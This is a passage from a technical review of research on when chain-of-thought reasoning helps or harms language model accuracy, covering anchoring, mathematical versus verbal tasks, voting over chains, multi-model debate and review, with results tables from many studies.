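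Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point gain as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. They argue that a fair comparison would use as much computation for direct answering, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the competition problems of the MATH dataset, but by almost nothing on CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA or PIQA. On the 13 datasets that mainly test knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, the gain was statistically significant in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro, whose exam questions include mathematics. Up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or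 the model's response. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, since its appearance depends partly on how the model wrote out its reasoning, but it identifies many of the questions that involve calculation.

Some verbal datasets were exceptions. Reasoning helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, and 6 on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. To solve a mystery, the model has to find the suspect who had a motive, the means and an opportunity. This rule is logical, but the model needs common sense to decide what counts as a motive. Sprague and colleagues therefore treat the difference between symbolic and other tasks as a matter of degree.

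### Planning a solution and carrying it out

To find out where the gain comes from, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. On GSM8K, the model wrote the plan as a short Python program. For the cafeteria problem, the program might set the number of apples to 23, subtract 20 and add 6. The experimenters then got the answer in one of three ways: the model stated it immediately, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. On logic problems, the plan was a set of logical formulas, and a theorem prover replaced the interpreter.

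Having a plan didn't account for most of the gain. The models usually had to work through the steps in writing to do well, especially when the problem involved heavy calculation. The external programs usually did even better. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by letting a model store and reuse intermediate results, which fits Li and colleagues' experiment with permutations.

This explains much of the contrast between mathematical and verbal tasks, even without anchoring. One CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The question requires no calculation, and writing out the reasoning doesn't help a model that would answer "waterfall" anyway.

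Reasoning can keep a model from using a tool that the task requires. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with thinking switched on tried to do a whole computation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. With thinking off, the same system ran code instead. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

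Word problems combine verbal and mathematical work because the model has to turn a story into a calculation. Correct arithmetic doesn't always expose a mistake in that translation. A model that assumes the cafeteria used the 6 apples instead of buying them gets −3, which is clearly impossible, but one that assumes the cafeteria bought the 20 apples gets 49, which looks plausible. In Wei and colleagues' sample of wrong answers to such problems, just over half of the chains had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

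### What a near-zero average can hide

An average gain of 0.7 points can occur when reasoning corrects many answers and makes nearly as many correct ones wrong, so a small gain does not show that reasoning had no effect. It also does not show that anchoring cancelled out a benefit, because the new errors may have other causes.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The hardest questions in one of their benchmarks, HiToM, involve four levels of belief about other people's beliefs. Qwen3-32B answered 58 of these questions correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Thinking increased the number of right answers from 97 to 107, but 40% of the answers that were right without thinking became wrong with it.

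Sprague and colleagues' averages don't show whether common-sense questions follow the same pattern. But they published all their models' outputs, so anyone could count how many answers chain-of-thought prompting corrected and how many it made wrong.

### Tasks on which reasoning makes models worse

Psychologists know of tasks that people do worse when they think in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used six of these to look for cases where reasoning harms models. They expected harm on three tasks, where the cause of the human difficulty should also affect a model:

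- In the grammar task, the model sees 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new string follows the same rules. The strings that don't follow them differ from a valid string by one letter.
- In the face task, the model picks the person in a photograph from five candidates. All five fit the same verbal description, including age group, eye colour and hair.
- In the exceptions task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes. One feature predicts the class for 80% of the vehicles, while each vehicle's unique colour identifies it with certainty. The model goes through the list up to 15 times and receives feedback after each guess.

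The detailed results come from Liu and colleagues' 2024 preprint and concern models from that year. In the table, each arrow points from the figure for direct answering to the figure for chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Grammar, accuracy | Faces, accuracy | Exceptions, passes needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
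| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | – |

On the grammar task, seven of the eight models tested with and without reasoning did worse with it. The reasoning model o1-preview answered 57.7% of a smaller set of problems correctly, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. That 36.3-point gap is the largest loss on the three tasks where Liu and colleagues expected harm, but the two models may differ in more than their reasoning. A more elaborate prompt that had GPT-4o explore several lines of thought raised its accuracy with reasoning only slightly, to 64.6%.

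Liu and colleagues expected chain of thought to do no harm on the other three tasks, either because people struggle for a reason that doesn't apply to models or because models did too badly without reasoning to get much worse. In one task, the model judges whether two statements contradict each other. GPT-4o was close to chance without reasoning, and on one set of sentences chain of thought raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.

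In another task, the model must work out how much water to put in a glass so that it reaches the rim at the same tilt as the water in a second glass. Reasoning made no significant difference. In the last task, the model chooses the best of four apartments from descriptions of 80 features. People struggle to remember so many details, but a model has them all in its prompt. When one apartment was clearly the best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

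The preprint concludes that reasoning did no harm on these three tasks, but the published version calls the effects mixed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they had to make to adapt the tasks for models may have removed the harm. Their approach shows that large losses exist and that research on people can sometimes predict them. Because they selected tasks where they had reason to expect harm, it doesn't show how common such losses are.

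### Anchoring on a rule or a poor fit with language

The exceptions task gives the best evidence of anchoring. When GPT-4o answered directly, it classified every vehicle correctly by its second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it reached about eight out of ten after four or five passes and never improved on that, even though feedback from earlier passes had already given it the right class of every vehicle. A model that always followed the 80% rule would score exactly eight out of ten. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the model to rely on the apparent rule and neglect the answers it had been given.

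If so, the model was anchored on the rule. But Liu and colleagues describe the text kept from earlier passes as containing only the problems, guesses and feedback. The model must therefore have arrived at the rule again before each guess, so any anchoring happened within a single chain, when the model stated the rule and then followed it without looking up the vehicle's class. An experimenter could test this by starting the chain with either the rule or a reminder of that vehicle's class and comparing the answers.

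Errors on the face task seem to arise more because language is poorly suited to the problem. The candidates all match the same description, so putting the face into words loses the details that distinguish them. That loss is enough to explain the errors without assuming that the model fixed on an early answer or rule.

Either explanation could apply to the grammar task. The model may settle on a simple wrong rule, or it may be unable to put many small regularities into words even if it can use them when it answers directly. Giving the model a correct written description of the grammar would help separate these possibilities. If accuracy recovered, the problem was probably a wrong rule, but if it stayed low, the model probably can't apply the description step by step.

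The grammar task also complicates the contrast between mathematical and verbal tasks. Its strings come from a formal system and every answer is either right or wrong, yet reasoning hurts performance. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on whether the model can write down useful steps, which it can do for many mathematical problems but apparently not for this task.

### Switching thinking on and off

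Models with a thinking mode allow a cleaner test, because the same model can answer with and without long reasoning. Gong and colleagues studied theory of mind in two such models and in pairs of different models from the same developer. They used HiToM, the conversation-based ToMATO, and ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states. The table gives accuracy first without extended reasoning, then with it.

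| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy slightly on ToMATO in every comparison and raised it slightly on ToMBench. The largest gains and losses were both on HiToM, where Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation is harmful. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in long responses, and o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest.

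A simpler explanation for part of this result is the limit on response length. Where possible, the researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM formed a large cluster at exactly that length, so the limit may have cut off many of them before the model had answered. The limit could also have penalised o3 at high effort. A similar artefact affected Jo's first experiment with the car-wash question.

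Other results from the study suggest that moderately long reasoning does help on HiToM. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose to 70.6%, well above its score in either mode. Chain-of-thought prompting also raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%. In HiToM's stories, the model must track who saw an object move and who told whom about it, which is close to a symbolic task.

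The average effect on common-sense questions is also small. *BrainBench* has 100 brainteasers, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Thinking raised accuracy on them from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. It helped most on questions about social intentions, by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Claude. But it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude's by 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase.

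These category results are very uncertain because each category has only five questions. The paper mentions ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, and its percentages fit three runs. With three runs, a change of 26.7 points is four responses out of 15. Even the overall gains are only nine or ten responses out of 300.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found that thinking models with 3 to 9 billion parameters did worse than similar non-thinking models on LogiQA2, a set of questions about the logic of written arguments. The thinking models averaged 54.1% and the non-thinking models 58.4%, even though the non-thinking models skipped necessary steps in 34.2% of their responses, compared with 20.3% for the thinking models. The researchers conclude that these shortcuts often worked because quickly recognizing an argument's structure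 helps answer the questions. The non-thinking models also wrote out their reasoning where the benchmark's standard prompt asked for it, so this is mainly a comparison of long and short reasoning.

In Lanham and colleagues' earlier study, reasoning often changed a model's answers on the original LogiQA but raised accuracy by only one point. Logic questions in ordinary language seem to gain less from reasoning than mathematics questions do, although logic is a formal system. A model has to decide what the words of an argument mean before it can apply a rule of logic.

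Thinking can also lower accuracy on purely formal tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if strings of letters were palindromes. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right on 95.2% of the 800 strings without thinking and 88.6% with it. Thinking made hardly any difference for Gemma4-31B.

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, found limited evidence that overthinking significantly harms the Qwen3 models on easy questions, although it makes answers slower and more expensive. They wrote 1,327 simple questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is, in 72 fields, and added 133 easy mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B used an average of 1,588 thinking tokens on these questions. Its accuracy was 98.1% with thinking and 95.9% without, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 99.3% with thinking and 97.4% without.

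The selection of questions limits what this result shows about anchoring. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a question only if another model, Llama-4-Maverick, gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. This removed most questions with a tempting wrong answer, where anchoring should do the most harm. When they searched specifically for consistent failures, they found responses in which a model identified the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. This overthinking is evidence against the idea that models always keep their first answer.

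### Whether the steps can be checked

Reasoning helps so much on mathematics because it helps with calculation, but a model might also be more likely to keep a wrong answer on a verbal task. Gong and colleagues suggest that formal problems have intermediate results that a model can check, so it gathers evidence as it reasons. Reasoning about other people's minds has few such results, and a longer chain may just add noise.

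Nyandwi and colleagues' data seem to support this. They had GPT-4o label flaws in each response, then calculated how often responses with at least one flaw still ended in the right answer. On MATH-500, this happened in 40.8% of flawed responses from thinking models and 17.8% of those from non-thinking models. On LogiQA2, the order reversed, with 11.1% for thinking models and 24.5% for non-thinking models.

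But Nyandwi and colleagues' measure of recovery does not require a model to correct anything. Their list of flaws includes shortcuts and lucky guesses, so a shortcut that happens to work counts as a recovery. The non-thinking models' higher rate on LogiQA2 may therefore reflect successful shortcuts. The judge also had access to the right answer, which could have influenced which steps it labelled as flaws.

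Theron found that four models without reasoning training ended with the right answer in only about 11% of the mathematical chains that contained an error. Correcting errors therefore cannot explain the large gains on mathematics in such models. Their written steps must have helped mainly by making the calculation possible.

For thinking models, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured the chance of reaching the right answer from each step of the response. With thinking switched on, this chance was high at every step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% without it. Nearly all of the increase came from responses where the chance had never been high, and little came from responses that went wrong and recovered. The paper takes this to mean that thinking solves more problems before the response begins. This is open to question, because a model that reliably corrects its mistakes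 later would also have a high chance of success at the first step.

The model must also be able to check its steps, and it may have no reliable way to do so even when a task's answers are fully checkable. A simple program can tell whether a string reads the same backwards, but a language model receives tokens that often contain several letters. In Larni and colleagues' tests, English words averaged 3.2 letters per token and random strings 1.9. Without thinking or worked examples, models counted the letters correctly in 97.7% of English words that formed one token, but in only 46.2% of those that formed six or more tokens.

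### Whether prior beliefs are weaker in mathematics

Models may also begin mathematical problems with a weaker preference for any particular answer. Wan and colleagues ranked algebra as least vulnerable to prior beliefs, and Boppana and colleagues could predict models' answers early for recall questions but not for graduate-level science questions. In Garcia's experiments, models rarely had the right answer to an arithmetic word problem after their first step.

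This explanation is hard to separate from the benefit of calculation, because a model that can't work out an answer in one pass has both a weak belief and a lot to gain from written steps. Larger gains where beliefs are weak therefore don't show that weak beliefs caused the gains.

Zhang and colleagues' questions about prime numbers help to separate the effect of a strong initial belief from that of the type of task, because GPT-4 strongly favoured a wrong answer on a mathematical task. It was usually wrong when it answered first but rarely wrong when it reasoned first. Calculation overcame the wrong belief, so a strong belief doesn't make a model keep its answer when its reasoning steps produce clear evidence against it.

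On verbal tasks, a model's existing beliefs can determine which evidence it finds. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes a model that had to search for information. With thinking on, the model recalled an existing belief about part of the question and wrote a search query to confirm it. With thinking off, it wrote a neutral query and found the answer on the first attempt. This closely resembles human confirmation bias because the model was looking for new information.

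### Whether wrong answers look less plausible

Most wrong answers to a calculation are implausible, while a verbal question may have several wrong answers that sound reasonable. But some mathematical problems also have a very tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

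*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models problems of this kind and found that a chain of thought helped them avoid the tempting wrong answer. ChatGPT models also solved a large majority of the problems when prompted to give the shortest possible answer. A tempting answer is therefore not enough to make reasoning fail. Working through the bat-and-ball problem leads to a calculation that contradicts the tempting answer, but nothing in the car-wash question forces a model to notice that the car has to be at the car wash.

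A harder test would change one condition in a familiar problem. Suppose that the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball. The ball now costs 10 cents, but a model that knows the original problem may recall 5 cents. If it also recalls the original equation, it can do the algebra correctly and confirm that $1.05 and $0.05 add up to $1.10. It would find the mistake only by rereading the question. The steps are as easy to check as before, so if models still failed when reasoning step by step, prior belief and the plausible wrong answer would explain the failure better than a lack of checkable steps.

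There is only indirect evidence on whether models solve a familiar version of a problem instead of the one they were given. Sprague and colleagues included a version of GSM8K with larger numbers to guard against memorised answers, but it leaves the conditions of each problem unchanged. Yang and colleagues planted reasoning about a slightly altered question in models' chains of thought, and the models often failed to return to the question they had received. A model that starts solving the familiar version without such planted reasoning may also fail to return, but the experiment doesn't show how often models start that way.

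Researchers can use verbal analogies to make a wrong answer tempting in a controlled way. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, combined two analogies in one puzzle. For example, one panel contains "library" and "story", the next contains "building" and "book", and a third contains "stable" and "layer". The solver has to supply "horse" and "cake", because library is to book as stable is to horse, and story is to building as layer is to cake. But "library" is also close in meaning to "building", and "story" to "book", which suggests the wrong pairing.

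All the Llama models that did well on single analogies were less accurate when the wrong pairs were closer in meaning than the right ones. Preliminary tests of whether chain-of-thought prompts would help were inconclusive, and models did worse when the prompt had them write out both possible pairings before answering.

A parallel experiment with 26 people suggests why. They could colour the words to highlight either pairing, and those who spent more time on the correct pairing did better. The misleading similarity seemed to hurt performance more among those who spent longer on the wrong pairing, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = .067). Working step by step may help only if the solver concentrates on the right interpretation. But the models in this study are old, and its results for chain-of-thought prompting are too preliminary to support a general conclusion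 about analogies.

### Multiple-choice and free answers

Researchers usually test verbal reasoning with multiple-choice questions, so the format might explain some of the difference. A list of options puts wrong answers in the prompt, and a model can find arguments for them. In Gong and colleagues' study, removing the options from HiToM raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

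In the responses examined, reasoning models given options often stopped following the story and looked for support for one option after another. This fits anchoring on the options, but the token limit is again a possible cause. Considering a long list of options uses tokens, so removing the list may have allowed more responses to finish. Aggarwal and colleagues found that each irrelevant option added to a simple question lengthened Qwen3 models' reasoning by about 42 tokens.

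Answer format can't explain the overall contrast between mathematical and verbal tasks. Sprague and colleagues also tested MuSiQue, which requires short written answers based on several facts, and found no overall gain from reasoning. On BiGGen Bench, where models write longer free responses, planning the response first improved results only mildly.

### Whether training explains the difference

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can verify, mostly to mathematics and coding problems. This training could teach a model to correct itself in mathematics but give it little practice at weighing social or common-sense considerations.

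Some of Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest that the habits models learn in mathematics don't suit other questions. Models thought much longer when the answer was a number, even if the question asked for a simple fact, and in four of five models this brought no significant gain in accuracy. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics makes models treat any number as a sign of a difficult calculation. One method for reducing unnecessary thinking cut tokens by 82% on the study's easy questions overall, but by only 37% on the non-mathematical ones. These results concern the length of reasoning, so they don't show that training makes a model keep wrong answers on verbal tasks.

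Training of this kind also cannot be the original cause, because Kojima and colleagues found in 2022, before developers had begun to train reasoning models, that step-by-step prompting greatly improved arithmetic but not common-sense answers. Some of the habits that distinguish reasoning models also appear without rewards. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 that had learned only from examples, before any reward-based training. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the other.

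Training that rewards verifiable answers may still widen the difference that calculation created between mathematical and verbal tasks. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model with the same method, some on mathematics problems and others on verbal questions with agreed answers. They could then test every copy on both kinds of task and count how many wrong first answers it corrects and how many right ones it changes to wrong ones.

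## Detecting anchoring and reducing it

A remedy for anchoring has to remove the anchor or add something the anchor has not influenced. A new chain of thought removes an unlucky first step, but it starts from the same question and the same prior belief. If the prompt contains a stray number or suggested answer, the simplest remedy is to delete it. If it has to stay, the model can restate it first, which lowered anchoring slightly in Kraishan's test. If the chain contains a premature conclusion, a check should leave that conclusion out. It therefore helps to find the source of an error before choosing a remedy.

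### Four checks on two errors

Two invented errors show how to do this. In the first, Omar wants to return a library book that is at his sister's house, an hour away. It is 4:30, and the library next door to him closes at 5. The model is asked whether he can return the book before closing time and says yes, because half an hour is plenty to go next door. In the second, a printer produces 18 posters an hour for 7 hours, and 29 of them are misprints. The model writes 18 × 7 = 136, subtracts 29 and answers that 107 posters are good, but the right answer is 97.

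| Check | What it can reveal | Library error | Poster error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 direct answers | Whether the model favours the wrong answer without reasoning | "Yes" 19 times | 97 six times, other answers scattered |
| Forced answers after each sentence of the chain | When the wrong answer first appears | "Yes" from the start | 107 only after "18 × 7 = 136" |
| 20 new chains | Whether the error recurs | "Yes" 18 times | 97 in 18 chains |
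| The doubtful point as a separate question in a new session | Whether the model has the knowledge it needs | It says that a borrower must have the book to return it | It says that 18 × 7 = 126 |

The library error comes from a prior belief that nearly every chain then justifies, even though the model has learned the fact those chains leave out. Sampling more chains would therefore just repeat the error. The poster error is a slip in one chain that the later steps carried forward, so a few more chains or a calculator would correct it.

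Each check has limits. A forced answer may be a guess that the model would not have kept. New chains can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement shows only that the answer is stable. The last check works only if someone suspects the right point, and the wording of the question can give the answer away. None of the four checks proves anchoring. To prove it, someone has to change the suspected anchor. If moving the library two hours away changes the model's answer to "no" but moving the book next door makes no difference, the model is relying on the wrong distance. The poster error would count as anchoring only if the model kept 136 after a check in the same text had given 126.

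### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency samples several chains independently and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 chains raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. This requires generating about 40 times as much text as a single chain.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and each of five chains is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five chains are right:

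P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 60%, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so accuracy rises to 68%. For p = 40%, it falls to 32%. With 101 chains, the figures would be about 98% and 2%. Voting makes the answer that the chains favour more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. In the library example, where a chain is right only 10% of the time, a vote of five would be right less than 1% of the time.

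If there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common. It can win with 30% of the chains if the wrong answers are scattered, as those from calculation errors often are. More chains don't improve accuracy on questions where one wrong answer is more common than the right one, although the *Guide* also states that they always do.

Average accuracy can hide these failures, because a few large gains can outweigh many losses. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question from two small non-reasoning models. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but on 56.6% of the questions it made the model less likely to be right. For Llama-3-8B, voting raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 65.7% of the questions.

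More votes cannot remove an error with a shared cause. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is right less than half the time. If a model's chance is below half on 30% of yes-or-no questions, even an unlimited vote will get about 30% wrong. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss from correlated errors as an effective number of votes:

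N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent ones. The paper tried giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this did not solve the problem.

Reasoning can make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. On MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers from the 8B model were the same rose from 38% without thinking to 51% with it. This probability rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset. But thinking also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems they got right in fewer than half of their attempts shrank by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much as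 before relative to the room for improvement. Althoubi also tested giving more weight to confident answers, and none of the 280 combinations tested across eight models and five datasets reliably beat a plain vote.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found a further limit with three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. A majority vote over 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 chains had the right answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could not have corrected most errors. Sampling eight more chains from the same model almost never produced a majority strong enough to change the vote.

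Liao and colleagues cut the compute needed for voting by up to 70% without losing accuracy by having a second model score the first steps and discarding the weak ones.

### Considering other answers

Reducing anchoring on a prior belief requires directing the model towards evidence against it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment on confirmation bias. The model receives three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. If it guesses "rising even numbers" when the rule is "rising numbers", testing 8, 10, 12 does not reveal the mistake because those numbers fit both rules, but testing 1, 3, 5 shows that the guess is too narrow.

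Two instructions that help people had mixed results in language models. One tells the model to propose numbers that are opposite in some respect to the previous ones. The other tells it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. In the paper's tests, the average success rate of six models with thinking on rose from 42% to 56%. In five models without thinking, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites instruction but fell to 13% with the two-rule instruction.

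All three Qwen3 models found the rule more often with thinking on, but a smaller share of their tests contradicted their current guess, so thinking did not itself make them test their guesses more critically. Feedback in this game can prove a guess wrong, but on a question like Omar's, arguing for the other answer adds no new facts. It helps only if it leads the model to mention where the book is.

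Another way to keep wrong answers from guiding the reasoning is to hide the options until the model has finished. Gong and colleagues found that this helped on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where the model's own answer often matched none of the options.

In a debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a simple vote among five copies, using seven datasets:

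| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Best form of debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Much of Qwen's difference comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and this form of debate 76%. On the five non-mathematical sets, the debate was as accurate as the vote or slightly more accurate with Qwen, but less accurate on four of the five with Llama.

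Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. They treat a copy's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the copy adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads. Suppose its counts total 10, with 6 for the right answer, and it reads five answers that each have a 60% chance of being right. On average it adds three right and two wrong, which gives 9 out of 15, still 60%. The expected belief never changes, but this result assumes that copies count answers without judging the arguments. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival analysis in which debate can beat voting if at least one response points strongly to the truth.

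Debate between copies of a model can also introduce an anchor, because each copy reads the others' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that on 53.0% of hard arithmetic problems, at least one copy of Ministral-3-8B got the right answer, but the group was right on only 20.7% after debating. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved little on the first vote and made unanimous wrong answers more common. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that by the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. A separate verification vote corrected some errors before the debate and none afterwards. It is therefore better to record the independent answers before a debate, because disagreement between them is a useful warning.

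### Starting again or reviewing in a new session

When a model is anchored on an early step, starting over may work better than repairing the answer. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small code models 378 programming tasks and allowed up to eight more attempts at a task if their program failed a test. In one condition, the model received only the original task. In the others, it also received its failed program, along with only a notice that it had failed, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the problem first.

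The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started again and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. Across the model sizes, 33% to 68% of retries produced almost the same program when the previous attempt was visible, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started again. The 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well in every condition, probably because its failed programs were better starting points. Starting again used the fewest tokens at every size. Showing the test output gave no measurable improvement over a bare failure notice, so in these experiments the tests were useful for recognising success but not for guiding repairs.

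*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests why a model should check a claim outside the conversation that produced it. The benchmark presents the same error either as the model's own output or as someone else's work. Models often failed to correct the error when it was presented as their own but corrected it when it was presented as someone else's, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding a word such as "Wait" after the error made the models more likely to correct themselves. These findings agree with the snowballing experiment, in which GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims in a separate session.

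Reviewing a whole document is harder than checking one claim. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 documents (code, tutorials and scripts). F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real, was 28.6% for a review in a new session, 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. The single review's score was not significantly lower than the new session's. Song first reported a clear advantage for the new session but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unreliable records. The new-session reviews found only 27.1% of the planted errors.

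A short context may also make rechecking more effective. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models reconsidered the same reasoning with and without a long extra text in the prompt. Telling them to check everything again helped in both cases, but it led to longer reviews and better answers when the prompt didn't include the extra text.

### Asking a second model

A second model can help if its prior beliefs differ from the first one's. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But different models can share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 9.6%, because it covers only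 models that were already wrong and had few options to choose from. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

How the second model takes part also matters. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, had one model review another's complete answer and warned the reviewer that the answer might be wrong. They tested 48 pairs of open models, with each model reviewing the other and thinking turned off. The result was more accurate than the better model answering alone in only 9 of the 96 cases.

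The reviewers anchored on the answers they read. One task was to count the numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B gave the right answer when working alone, but as a reviewer it copied the incomplete list, even though it had correctly written that the primes could go up to 31. When the first model was wrong and the reviewer would have been right alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time if the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% if it was the weaker one.

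Review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as asking the stronger model alone. Having both models answer independently and then choosing between their answers was cheaper than review and 2.7 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate. Asking the reviewer to give its own answer first did not make that answer independent, because the other model's solution was already in the reviewer's prompt.

Ma and Zhang likewise found that a more accurate second model could correct many of a weaker model's votes, but that using the second model alone worked at least as well. A second model may be more useful for finding errors in long documents. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed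 pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from using two different models.

### Programs and solvers

A program can remove calculation slips and the later errors they cause. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, each model wrote eight programs for a problem and changed its original vote if at least six gave the same alternative answer. Per 100 cases, this corrected 2.59 wrong votes and made no right ones wrong. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.81 and made 0.67 wrong. The gains were modest because a program only helps if the model has understood the problem and translated it correctly.

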